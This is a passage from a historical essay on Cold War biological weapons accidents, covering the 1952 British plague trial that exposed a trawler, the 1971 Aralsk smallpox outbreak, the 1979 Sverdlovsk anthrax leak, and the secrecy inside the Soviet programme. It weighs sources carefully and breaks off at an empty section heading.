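This is one of the clearest cases of overestimated control in these programmes. The captain could see the trawler and could have waited, but he went ahead because he believed he could turn it away. He reported to the Admiralty that the *Carella* had disregarded signals and crossed the area after the release, which made the trawler sound responsible. The Admiralty nevertheless decided that he had made an "error of judgment". One official sympathetically compared his decision to "trying to get off the last shoot at the end of the day".

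That comparison also suggests that the pressure came from the trial schedule. The captain had a last chance to finish a test before the series ended, and there is no evidence that he was thinking about the Soviet Union. A naval officer's widow told Leigh and Lashmar, in the 1985 newspaper story *Britain's secret plague bomb sprayed trawler, says report*, that the team had often had to wait for the right wind. In their story, the officers noticed the trawler just as the release began, but according to the Admiralty file, the captain continued after it came into view. The file deserves more trust here, because the Navy compiled it soon afterwards and it is less flattering to the captain. History News Network's *Operation Cauldron*, a summary of a BBC programme that used declassified documents, also reports that he continued after the trawler came into view.

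Brian Balmer, who studies the history of secret science, used the archives to reconstruct the government's response. He found, according to Wellerstein's (2013) review of his *Secrecy and Science*, that officials did not notify the crew, because that would have revealed what the Navy was testing. Instead, they had the Navy shadow the trawler, intending to contact the men and save their lives if the trawler reported a medical emergency. The title of Balmer's earlier article on the incident, "How does an accident become an experiment?", is apt, since the government was now waiting to see whether eighteen men who knew nothing about it would develop plague.

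The plan was a poor safeguard. Leigh and Lashmar write that pneumonic plague takes about six days to incubate and then kills within three or four. The *Carella* docked at its home port, Fleetwood in Lancashire, only two days after the release, and its crew mixed with people ashore as usual before leaving for the fishing grounds off Iceland. A destroyer followed with a doctor on standby, and a fishery protection vessel later had orders to stay within 50 miles and listen for distress calls. The plan depended on the fishermen recognising that they were seriously ill and calling for help while treatment could still work. The Navy was also supposed to keep the trawler out of foreign ports if disease broke out. The watch ended at 19.00 on 6 October, exactly three weeks after the release. Nobody had fallen ill, probably because the germs were less effective than the weapon's designers had hoped.

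The captain had misjudged the danger, but the officials in London understood it well enough to arrange a doctor and a three-week watch. They knowingly accepted a risk to the crew and to the people of Fleetwood to protect a secret. The decision went up to ministers and to Rab Butler, who was standing in for Winston Churchill as prime minister. One motive was to keep the trials from the Soviet Union, though for many of them the fear of a public scandal would have been reason enough.

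Ten days after the watch ended, the Admiralty ordered all the signals about the incident to be burned and kept one complete file. Later ministers may therefore not have known about it. In 1979 the defence secretary, Francis Pym, assured a member of Parliament that the trials "did not impinge in any way on the general public". Leigh and Lashmar saw no reason to think that he knew the truth. The head of Porton Down had less excuse for not knowing in 1994, nine years after the newspaper story. In a letter to another member, reported by The Herald, he wrote that there was "no cause to believe" that the trials had endangered the public.

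The Navy learned from the 1952 intrusion and moved the control position for the 1953 trials to give the officer in charge a clear view to the north. That summer two small freighters crossed the area while the danger signals were showing, although no test was under way. Three intrusions in two summers suggest that ships routinely entered the zone and that the planners of 1952 should have expected one.

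### Vozrozhdeniye Island

The Soviet Union had a more isolated site, the island of Vozrozhdeniye in the Aral Sea. It first tested germ weapons there in 1936 and 1937, and reopened the range in 1952. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, point out that the wind in the testing season usually blew south, where the mainland was about 125 kilometres away. They conclude that the risk of germs reaching populated areas was "extremely low".

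Tucker and Zilinskas made that judgement three decades after the outbreak their book describes. No forecast by the Soviet planners is known, so the phrase isn't evidence of what they believed. The planners may well have reasoned the same way, since they chose a remote island. But that reasoning about the danger to towns on the shore leaves out the boats that crossed the sea and returned to those towns.

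### Smallpox in Aralsk

In the summer of 1971 a research ship, the *Lev Berg*, toured the Aral Sea to study its fish. A scientist on board fell ill with smallpox and passed it to her younger brother, a schoolboy in Aralsk, a small city on the northern shore. Ten people caught the disease between August and October. Three of them died, an adult and two babies, all unvaccinated.

Once doctors recognised the disease, the authorities stopped traffic in and out of the city, isolated hundreds of people who might have been exposed and vaccinated about 50,000 residents in less than two weeks. The outbreak ended without spreading further. The population had been poorly protected. In the first two school grades, 24 per cent of the children had never been vaccinated, and many of the others reacted to the new vaccine as if they had never been vaccinated either.

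The Soviet government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization, although an international agreement required it to. This is weak evidence that it was hiding a weapons test. Tucker and Zilinskas note that Soviet officials often kept epidemics quiet to protect the country's image, so they would probably have hidden a natural outbreak too.

### The dispute over the cause

The Soviet health officials who investigated the outbreak thought it was natural. Their secret report suggested that the scientist had caught smallpox ashore at one of three ports, or that the virus had come overland from Afghanistan, where the disease was still common. The report was not propaganda, since it was not written for the public, but the officials may not have known about the tests on the island, or may have known that they should not mention them.

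Bakyt Atshabar, the Kazakh scientist who gave the report to Tucker and Zilinskas, finds the Afghan route implausible, because the virus would have had to pass through Tajikistan and Uzbekistan without anyone reporting a case. Anyone who argues for a natural source also has to explain why smallpox appeared in a country that had eliminated its own strains in 1936 and had seen no imported outbreak since 1961.

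Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, interviewed survivors and argued that the source was a weapons test. The scientist told him she had stayed on the ship, which contradicts the official report. The ship had passed near Vozrozhdeniye during the testing season, and he concluded that germs from the island had reached her on deck. He also thought the virus might be an unusually dangerous strain, because all three patients who died had a rare form of smallpox that causes severe bleeding.

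The dates are consistent with his theory but do not prove it. Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover, in an expert commentary published with Tucker and Zilinskas, worked backwards from the brother's first symptoms on 27 August. The official report dates his sister's illness to 6 August, 21 days earlier, which is a long gap for smallpox. Atlas and Clover think 11 August more likely. Since the disease usually takes 11 to 15 days to appear, she was probably exposed at the end of July. Crew members went ashore at one port on 29 July and at another on 31 July, and the ship passed the island on 30 July. She could therefore have been infected near the island or at either port, and his theory depends largely on whether she remembered correctly, some thirty years later, that she had stayed on board.

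Janet Gilsdorf, another commentator, agreed that the timing was consistent with a test but would not rule out some other exposure during the voyage. She argued that the region's governments had many reasons not to report smallpox, so the lack of recorded cases in the ports proves little. She also asked why nobody else on the ship seems to have become ill. A cloud passing over the deck might have infected several people, though the others may have been indoors or better protected by vaccination.

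The severity of the disease is weaker evidence. Gilsdorf points out that the bleeding form seems to depend more on the patient than on the strain. Atlas and Clover think poor vaccination explains why supposedly immune people fell ill, and mass vaccination did stop the outbreak. These objections weaken the case for an unusually potent virus, but an ordinary strain could also have escaped from a test.

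General Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, gave the most direct testimony. He told *Moscow News* in 2001 that the army had tested smallpox on the island and that the test had infected a woman on a research ship. He said the ship had come within 15 kilometres of the island, although vessels had to stay at least 40 kilometres away. He also claimed that he had barred trains from stopping at Aralsk and had told Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, about the cause.

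Burgasov's admission makes a weapons test considerably more likely. He was senior enough to know, his account agrees with Zelicoff's reconstruction, and he had little to gain by inventing a test that embarrassed the state he had served. But his account also credited him with saving the country from an epidemic, and he got at least one important fact wrong when he said that everyone the woman infected had died. He had also spent years defending the official denial of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. Tucker and Zilinskas call a weapons test the likely origin. Records of the army's activities on the island at the end of July 1971 could settle the matter, but Russia has not released them.

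If Burgasov's account is right, the planners set a wide exclusion zone to allow for the wind but failed to keep a ship out of it, much as the Royal Navy had failed to do off Lewis. At least one man near the top of the Soviet state would also have known about the accident within weeks. The army kept testing germs on Vozrozhdeniye for roughly two more decades, so any leaders who knew what had happened in Aralsk were accepting a danger they knew was real.

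Local people have blamed the island for other disasters, not always convincingly. Atshabar writes that open-air tests almost certainly killed hundreds of thousands of saiga antelope in 1984 and 1989, but officials blamed pasteurellosis, a bacterial disease. In 2015, long after the range had closed, a closely related infection killed more than 200,000 saiga in Kazakhstan within weeks, which makes the official explanation much more plausible.

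In the mid-1950s, soon after the army had rebuilt its test range on an island in the Aral Sea, Soviet planners decided to divert the rivers that fed the sea and use the water to grow cotton. As the sea shrank, the island grew from 216 square kilometres in 1960 to about 2,000 in 2000. The army had buried anthrax in pits there in 1988, and some of the spores had survived the attempt to kill them. Late in 2001 the water on one side dried up completely, and people looking for scrap metal could reach the old range by land.

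## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979

The Soviet army tested germs on a remote island, but it made anthrax weapons in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. In 1949 the army opened a laboratory on the grounds of an old infantry school, then well outside the city. Over the next fifteen years Sverdlovsk grew around the base, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, an article by scientists who have studied the accident. The Ministry of Defence still decided to expand the site into a production plant. By 1979 about 5,000 people lived in the apartment blocks of the base, Compound 19, and another 10,000 lived next door in Compound 32, an ordinary army base. To the south lay a neighbourhood of small houses and a ceramics factory.

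The planners left no known assessment of the risk, but their decisions give some idea of what they believed. They had the plant's workers vaccinated, so they took the danger inside the building seriously. They relied on exhaust filters to protect everyone outside. The commanders probably would not have housed so many of their own people beside the plant if they had expected a leak. This suggests that they misjudged the risk, though they may have given it little thought.

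### April and May 1979

Anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19 on Monday 2 April. The first patient with a known date of onset fell ill two days later, and sheep began to die in villages south of the city at about the same time. On 7 and 8 April hospital doctors noticed that apparently healthy workers were dying suddenly, and they feared a contagious disease. According to *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* (Guillemin, 2002), some doctors and nurses refused to come to work, and a few others stayed at their hospitals to avoid infecting their families. On 9 April city officials called Moscow for help. The next day the pathologist Faina Abramova recognised a pattern of bleeding in the brain that is typical of anthrax. A laboratory test confirmed the disease on 11 April, by which time 21 people had died.

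The authorities then responded quickly. Vladimir Nikiforov, a specialist from Moscow, arrived on 12 April and told the medical staff that anthrax does not spread from person to person. Ambulances took patients to a single hospital. Medical teams disinfected victims' homes and gave antibiotics to their households. Fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings, police shot stray dogs, and the city paved several dirt streets.

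In mid-April clinics began offering a vaccine to healthy adults in the affected district. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), the main scientific investigation, reports that about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people eligible had at least one dose. Guillemin's later account puts the number vaccinated nearer 30,000 and says that side effects and distrust of the government kept people away.

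Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who later spoke about the smallpox in Aralsk, ran the public health campaign, which blamed infected meat. Posters and newspapers warned people against uninspected meat and sick animals, and officials at highway checkpoints burned meat coming in from the south. The story was believable because anthrax was endemic among the region's livestock and animals really were dying.

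The KGB helped to protect the official story that tainted meat had caused the outbreak. According to *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek's memoir of the Soviet programme, KGB officers confiscated hospital records, and some posed as doctors and visited bereaved families with false death certificates. The authorities also jailed several black-market traders for selling bad meat. Alibek later became a senior manager in Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian branch, but he was not in Sverdlovsk at the time and collected these stories afterwards.

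### How many people died

Most accounts give either 66 or 68 deaths. The KGB recorded 64 names in 1979. After President Yeltsin promised pensions to the victims' families in 1992, four more families came forward, which brought the official list to 68. Meselson and colleagues reached 66 by removing three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and adding an unidentified man whose autopsy did.

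Some estimates of the death toll are much higher. A scientist who had worked at the plant told Alibek that 105 people had died. Milton Leitenberg, a researcher on biological weapons, writes that the true number may be around 100 (Leitenberg, in *Correcting The Congressional Testimony of Dr. David Morens*). Early reports in the émigré press put the toll at a thousand, and an American Air Force summary from about 1980 recorded unofficial estimates of up to 2,000.

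Guillemin, a sociologist who interviewed the victims' families, gives good reasons to doubt that hundreds of deaths went uncounted. The notes and tissue samples that Abramova hid from the KGB contain no sign of so many cases. The part of the cemetery set aside for anthrax victims holds only about sixty graves. The pensions gave relatives a reason to come forward, and Guillemin's team repeatedly canvassed the district for unrecorded cases. A smaller undercount is still possible, especially inside Compound 19, where the investigators could not visit households and relied on what officers told them.

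### Tracing the cloud

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised Kissinger in 1969, led a team to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Most of the hospital records were gone, so the team worked from the official list of the dead, gravestones, notes the pathologists had hidden and the few hospital documents that survived. It also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their relatives.

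A map of the victims' homes was not very revealing, because about a third of the dead had lived outside the affected district. So Guillemin asked the families where each person had been during the day in the first week of April. The team knew where 66 patients, including some survivors, had lived and worked. It could place 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

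Five of the victims helped to date the leak. They lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32. The classes began on the morning of 2 April, according to one family's diary, and the men went home every evening. If they breathed in the spores at the base, they must have done so during the day that week.

The team then compared the strip with the animal deaths and the weather. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the base. Readings from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along that line for most of 2 April. It did not blow that way at any other time between the start of the classes and the first human illness, and it rarely did during the rest of the month. The team concluded that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April.

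Bad meat is unlikely to explain why the victims were people who had been downwind of one military base on one particular day, since it could have made people ill in many parts of the city. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) also describes an autopsy study in which pathologists found that the victims had inhaled the spores.

One objection was that a leak from the base should have caused many more cases close to it than further away. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it thins, so it can reach more people at a distance. They added that nobody knew exactly where the people in the two compounds had been. They could not explain why no known patient was younger than 24, although children must have been exposed.

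This method could trace the cloud back to the base but could not show what had happened inside the base. The study concluded that the cause of the release and the work under way at the time were still unknown. It also did not prove that the plant was making weapons. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness*, an article for The New York Times, noted that the team's findings could conceivably fit an accident in a large research experiment, which the Biological Weapons Convention might have allowed. But he asked why the Soviet Union would have lied so elaborately about a mere research accident. The evidence that Compound 19 produced weapons comes from people who knew the programme.

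### The missing filter

The usual explanation for the leak is that workers removed a filter from the exhaust system and the next shift started the machines without it. Wampler and Blanton (2001) treat this as established in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary. In Alibek's account, the best-known version, a technician took out a clogged filter and left a note for the shift supervisor, Lieutenant Colonel Nikolai Chernyshov, who should have recorded the removal in the logbook but did not. The manager of the next shift read the log, saw nothing unusual and ordered the machines on. A worker noticed several hours later that the filter was missing.

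Alibek heard this from people who had been at the plant and from officers who had worked on the clean-up. The closest he came to hearing it from a direct witness was in 1984, when Chernyshov, who by then worked for him in Kazakhstan, visited his office with a colleague. The colleague told the story and cheerfully said that Chernyshov had "killed all those people". Chernyshov's hands shook, but he said nothing and eventually walked out. Leitenberg attributes the filter account to Chernyshov himself and cites Alibek's book, but Chernyshov never confirms the account there. His silence is some evidence that he felt responsible, but little evidence for the details.

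Alibek also gets the date wrong. He puts the leak on the evening of Friday 30 March and suggests that the KGB altered medical records to hide this. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in 2001, Guillemin replied that the wind was blowing in the opposite direction that night and that more than a dozen of the victims were nowhere near the neighbourhood. The investigators obtained the weather readings from an archive in Colorado, so the KGB would have found them much harder to alter than medical records. Guillemin thought it "perfectly possible" that a missing filter had caused the leak, but said there was no reliable evidence for this.

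The account in Scientific American differs from Alibek's on several points. On 2 April the day crew removed two filters to check how well they were working, and later claimed to have told the operations centre not to use that machine. The night crew did not get the message. Another filter then clogged and burst, and the crew needed three hours to shut the system down. This account draws on interviews with people who worked in the city or knew someone who had been inside the institute, and on what defectors had already published, so it is not fully independent of Alibek's. Its timing is also doubtful, because a leak at night would probably have missed the reservists, and the readings show wind in the right direction only from four in the morning until seven in the evening.

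In both versions, filters were missing and the workers on shift did not know. That is probably what happened, though Guillemin has also said the filtration system may simply have been outdated.

Production pressure may have contributed. Alibek calls Compound 19 the army's busiest production plant, with three shifts working around the clock and only brief maintenance checks between them. Frequent handovers give people more chances to forget something, and he wonders whether Chernyshov was overtired. But neither version mentions a target the crew was struggling to meet or an order to run without filters. Alibek also describes workers hurrying home on a Friday night, but this does not fit a leak on a Monday, and hurrying home is not evidence of pressure to produce more.

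An ordinary maintenance lapse therefore explains the leak better than production pressure does. Clogged filters were common, and the army had a rule for recording them, which somebody apparently didn't follow. If rivalry with the West contributed, it probably did so earlier, when the ministry chose to expand a weapons plant surrounded by a city.

### What secrecy cost

If either filter account is right, people at the plant knew about the leak within hours. Alibek writes that several senior officers heard of it, but that nobody alerted the city or the Ministry of Defence until people began to die. Scientific American instead reports that the base commander told the ministry about the accident and was ordered to keep quiet. Guillemin allows that the military may not have realised at first that it had caused a catastrophe. But a Compound 19 employee fell ill on 7 April and died two days later,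 and after that the base would have found it hard to miss the link between the leak and the illnesses.

Hospital officials had heard only that they should prepare for some kind of infectious disease, according to a Los Angeles Times report that Dawn reprinted, so the city's doctors had to identify the disease themselves. The lack of information mattered because antibiotics work much better against inhaled anthrax if patients take them before they feel ill. Those who died had most often fallen ill nine or ten days after exposure. A warning on 3 April would have reached nearly all of them while they were still healthy.

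The diagnosis came nine days after the leak, and 45 of the 66 recorded deaths came after that. Because officials were still blaming meat, the medical teams gave antibiotics to victims' households but not to everyone who had been downwind. Seventeen people died without reaching a hospital, even though the emergency response had begun. Guillemin thinks most of them had probably dismissed their early symptoms. An honest warning would probably have saved a large share of the later victims, though nobody can say exactly how many.

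Alibek thinks the clean-up worsened the outbreak because hosing and scrubbing stirred up spores that had settled. Meselson and colleagues found little support for this. New fatal cases fell steadily from week to week, as they would after a single exposure, and the late deaths are consistent with a disease that can take more than a month to appear.

The army had built an anthrax plant in a city without knowing how long an outbreak there might last. A general who was there told Alibek that the army's experts had assumed a brief exposure and a clean-up of a few days, and could not understand why people kept dying for a month and a half. Western specialists also believed that inhaled anthrax killed within days, although American experiments on monkeys had suggested that spores could lie dormant in the lungs for weeks.

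### The cover story abroad

The same mistake about timing made the meat story more convincing abroad. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident in October 1979, and the United States challenged Moscow about it the following March. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat and accused Washington of stirring up the arms race. American intelligence analysts concluded that spores had leaked from the base. But they too thought inhaled anthrax killed quickly, so they supposed the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. They also believed early reports of an explosion and hundreds of deaths, both probably wrong.

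The CIA asked Meselson to examine its evidence. He was sceptical, partly because much of it was second-hand and partly because an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. He also had reason to distrust the government's experts. The Reagan administration was accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and Meselson helped show that the samples were bee droppings full of pollen.

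In 1986 Meselson discussed the outbreak with health officials in Moscow. He told American officials that neither government had a satisfactory account, but that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together". The State Department complained that he had not pursued the tough questions. In April 1988 he arranged for Burgasov and other Soviet doctors to present their case in the United States. They described 96 patients, 64 of whom had died, and said all the dead had eaten infected meat. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The journal *Science* reported that the epidemic had lost much of its mystery.

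The CIA remained unconvinced. Its analysts criticised, among other things, the claim that more men had died because the head of a household got the largest portion of meat. Before the trip, Alibek, by then Biopreparat's scientific chief, had refused his superiors' request to approve Burgasov's paper. He thought no serious epidemiologist would believe that people had kept eating bad meat for weeks after the first deaths, and the paper's success astonished him.

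Meselson's mistake shows how hard it can be to check a secret programme from outside. He was a careful scientist with access to classified material, and he kept asking to visit the city, which was closed to foreigners. But the evidence that settled the question was there, in hidden autopsy notes and families' memories. Hot Air's *It took more than a decade for a 1979 Soviet lab* (2021) quotes his later remark to The New York Times that people can make "a completely crazy story" plausible by the way they design it.

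In 1990, Russian newspapers published interviews with doctors who doubted the official story. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, was Russia's president by 1992. In February of that year he told President Bush that a military accident had caused the outbreak, and in May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause".

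Yeltsin also said that Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had ordered the production facilities scrapped after the accident. He said he believed this had been done until he learned that the work had simply moved. This part of his account needs more caution because it excuses his silence. When the interviewer asked why he had not spoken earlier, he said that nobody had asked him.

Russian officials soon went back to denying it. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the defence ministry said his computer analysis favoured sabotage and claimed that nobody on the base had fallen ill. Yet the Russian government's own list of the dead includes five people who lived in Compound 19.

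### After the accident

Party leaders suspended production at Compound 19, and the army lobbied hard to restart it. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, then ordered the work moved to Stepnogorsk, a remote Biopreparat site in northern Kazakhstan. Alibek dates the decree to 1981 in one place and 1982 in another. Compound 19 stayed open for research and storage.

According to Alibek, production moved from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk mainly because Western governments were now watching Sverdlovsk. The move took production out of a large city, but several thousand people at Stepnogorsk worked in the same compound for an enterprise making pesticides and fertiliser, and the managers could not tell them what their new neighbours were doing.

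Some people in the programme did learn about containment. In February 1981 General Vladimir Lebedinsky, who had taken over the army's biological directorate, toured a Biopreparat plant. He joked that it had a lot of glass for such a small amount of germs and said the army's installations did not need all that. A senior Party official replied that with such precautions he might have avoided Sverdlovsk. The ground around the Stepnogorsk plant was bare of vegetation, partly as a precaution against a leak. Alibek says he applied other lessons from the accident to the plants he managed.

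He had to learn those lessons from gossip because the authorities never held a thorough inquiry. An inquiry would have raised awkward questions even inside the government. At Camp Detrick, Wedum's staff had investigated single infections, but the Soviet army circulated no findings after more than sixty deaths. It transferred Chernyshov to Stepnogorsk without telling Alibek that Chernyshov had played a part in the accident. Smaller accidents also went unreported. In the year after the leak, an officer at Compound 19 was escorting carts of anthrax containers to a bunker when one cart hit a bump and a container fell open. He closed it and had disinfectant poured around it, but he told Alibek that he did not inform his superiors.

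The accident interrupted anthrax production for a few years but does not seem to have slowed the programme as a whole. Alibek recalls that the pressure to produce more weapons grew every month and that Stepnogorsk had almost unlimited money. The security services also tightened their control over the other laboratories. Alibek thought Party officials understood how lethal the weapons were but not how dangerous they were to make. If he was right, the leadership ordered a larger plant without the information an honest inquiry into Sverdlovsk would have given it.

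## What Soviet leaders knew about their own biological programme

Soviet leaders could judge the dangers of their biological programme only if the people who ran it reported to them honestly. The programme was illegal from 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, and its managers hid it from foreign governments and from most of their own staff. The managers also misled the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country, about some of their work.

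### Why Moscow expanded the programme

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the decision to expand the programme to the end of 1971, about four months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so Soviet leaders were already preparing to break the treaty when they signed it. They ran little risk of discovery, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed the on-site inspections that a British draft proposed. The American government did not expect much of the treaty either. The journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2011) that Nixon privately called it a "silly biological warfare thing which doesn't mean anything" on the day he signed it.

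Much of the pressure for the expansion came from scientists. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, largely because the authorities had for decades backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and suppressed his opponents. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist in his thirties and one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, wanted money to catch up. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov concluded that he would get it fastest by stressing the military uses of genetic engineering and arguing that the Pentagon was likely to exploit them.

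Ovchinnikov reportedly set out his case in a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, modelled on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons in 1938. This description of the memorandum comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected. He had not read it but had heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. CISSM (2013), the University of Maryland research centre where Leitenberg works, lists three other scientists who joined in such an appeal in 1971. Ovchinnikov is also supposed to have said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had no personal interest in the weapons and saw them as a way to gain power and to fund colleagues he favoured.

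Ovchinnikov could not make the decision himself. The Politburo usually left such matters to the General Staff. The main advocate of biological weapons there was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the existing programme for many years. The General Staff believed the United States was ahead in the overall balance of power, and after the border clashes of 1969 it was also preparing for a possible war with China. But the Defence Ministry as a whole was not enthusiastic about genetic engineering, according to CISSM, and partly kept to its older methods.

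Some officials also saw a chance to gain a cheap advantage by surprise. In July 1989 Yuri Kalinin, who ran Biopreparat, the programme's civilian branch, told a Politburo commission that where conventional weapons cost $2,000, nuclear ones cost $800, chemical ones $60 and biological ones $1. Hoffman found these figures in an official's notes. But Kalinin was speaking almost eighteen years after the decision and had a budget to defend, so his comparison is weak evidence of what Brezhnev's advisers thought in 1971.

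The hope of surprise is hard to reconcile with the other common explanation, that Moscow did not believe Nixon's renunciation, because anyone who expected a one-sided advantage must have thought that the Americans had stopped. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, described the policy as pure deception by the Defence Ministry and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. By his account, the Soviet Union was not racing anyone. If the leaders sincerely believed that an American programme continued in secret, they were racing against a programme that had already ended.

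Both views probably had supporters in Moscow, but those who thought the American programme continued did little to check. When the United States converted its weapons laboratories to other uses, it invited Soviet ministers to visit, and they were dismissive. Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed programme could be taking place, but its officers had little reason to correct the mistake. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official who worked on arms control, recalled that the KGB was most afraid of underestimating a threat and therefore overestimated it. Cross and Carus conclude that internal politics, bureaucracy and perceptions of threat drove the few large military programmes after 1945. The Soviet expansion fits this well, since the scientists who warned of American progress were also asking for money.

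### The American deception

American agencies gave Moscow a reason to doubt Nixon. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army tried to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they kept sending messages through a double agent, now claiming that the United States still had a secret offensive programme.

The president's staff did not know about this. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the campaign only in 1971, and that it had stopped by the middle of that year. According to CISSM, the council found out because one person at an FBI briefing for State Department officials saw the problem and passed the information on. Kissinger chaired a committee that was supposed to oversee covert operations, but some of the FBI's fell outside its remit. Nixon had made a promise to the world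 while his own government was telling Moscow that he was breaking it, so American leaders, like the Soviet leaders, did not know what their officials were doing.

In 2011 Hoffman still treated the campaign's existence as an open question. Others regard it as established but disagree about its effect. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the campaign "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme and thought it might have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the campaign had not affected the decision to violate the treaty.

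He based this on interviews with former officials and scientists, none of whom had heard of the American messages, and on Central Committee papers that never mention them. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, and nobody would expect them to discuss an intelligence report from 1970. The messages also stopped only about six months before the Central Committee acted, so the campaign may have strengthened the Soviet leaders' suspicions. Even so, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would have pressed their case without it.

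### Inside Biopreparat

Biopreparat did much of the new work. The government set it up in 1973 as a civilian enterprise, and many of its roughly forty sites did make medicines and veterinary products. But the Defence Ministry paid for it, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, which relies partly on Alibek's figures, reports that about 30,000 of the some 65,000 people in the weapons programme were Biopreparat employees.

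Smithson has visited sixteen of the programme's sites and interviewed more than a hundred of its scientists. She describes four levels of secrecy:

- New recruits got what looked like ordinary research jobs, with instructions not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories.
- At the second level they learned that their work was military, but their superiors told them that it was purely for defence against an aggressive American programme.
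- At the third they learned that the work was offensive.
- At the fourth they received information about particular weapons and some of the links between them.

Vector, the programme's virus institute in Siberia, had 4,200 staff, and CISSM reports that only thirty were cleared to know that its purpose was offensive.

It is less certain how many of the others were unaware of the programme's purpose. Igor Domaradsky, who headed Biopreparat's research council, said that only someone very naive could fail to see what the work was for. Scientists noticed the heavy security around nearby buildings and drew their own conclusions. Those in the military institutes knew about the treaty, and their superiors told them that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat's scientists say that nobody told them about it. This claim is convenient for them, but it fits with *Pravda*'s coverage, which reported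 that the treaty had come into force but omitted the articles containing the ban. The KGB gave occasional briefings on the American threat but never presented any evidence. The levels of clearance probably did more to keep people from discussing the work than from guessing its purpose.

Scientists who disliked the work had no safe way to say so. Each institute had two KGB departments, which controlled documents and communications, and the programme's own judges and lawyers handled any legal dispute. Censors read newspapers before publication. Many scientists lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, and they would lose their good pay and access to special shops if they fell out of favour. Smithson writes that one scientist vomited within minutes of learning the purpose of the work, and that many objected on grounds of conscience but thought they would face extreme consequences if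 they left.

These arrangements also kept bad news about safety from spreading. A scientist who could not discuss work with the laboratory next door could not easily find out that it had had the same accident. Even Camp Detrick had struggled to get people to report minor mistakes, and Biopreparat's staff were also watched by the secret police. As Smithson points out, people in the Soviet economy routinely falsified production records to meet unrealistic plans. Managers with that experience would have learned not to volunteer problems.

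According to CISSM, three groups set the programme's policy between them: the army's biological directorate, the Military-Industrial Commission (which oversaw all weapons development), and two or three members of the Central Committee's staff. No parliamentary committee or outside body could question them. The Politburo therefore relied for information on people whose careers and budgets would suffer if the news was bad.

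### The death of Nikolai Ustinov

By the 1980s many of the programme's laboratories had good safety equipment. Smithson describes airlocks, filtered exhaust, suits with their own air supply and isolation wards for infected staff. These were a great improvement on the open benches of wartime Camp Detrick.

In May 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at Vector, was injecting guinea pigs with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in a high-containment suite. He was wearing two layers of thin gloves instead of the thick mitts usually worn for work with animals. He pricked himself with a contaminated needle and died. The pathologist who performed the autopsy reportedly caught the infection and died too, though the evidence for this second death is largely Alibek's account. Vector has confirmed the first death. In The Moscow Times' *Scientist Dies in Lab Accident*, a spokeswoman said that one researcher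 had died of Marburg in 1988 and that another worker had caught it in 1990 and survived.

The barriers around the suite protected the people outside it, but not Ustinov, who wore thin gloves without the mitts. Either he thought the thin gloves were good enough, or people in the laboratory had got used to working without the mitts, and nobody stopped the experiment. The institute had also failed to prepare for an infection. It kept none of the antiserum that doctors might have tried, which it would have stocked if it had expected accidents. Smithson says that Ustinov died because of this, but that claim is too strong because no treatment for Marburg had been shown to work.

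Whether competition with the United States contributed is less clear. Managers pushed the scientists to work long hours, which makes mistakes more likely, and often urged them to build better weapons than the Americans. But no account connects this pressure with what Ustinov did that day. The newspaper article was about another Vector scientist, who died in 2004 after a third accidental infection at the institute. Russia had officially ended the weapons programme by then, so a fatal laboratory accident could evidently happen there without a declared race. Three known infections in sixteen years cannot show whether Vector was worse than similar laboratories elsewhere without a count of how many people handled such viruses.

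### The Kremlin papers

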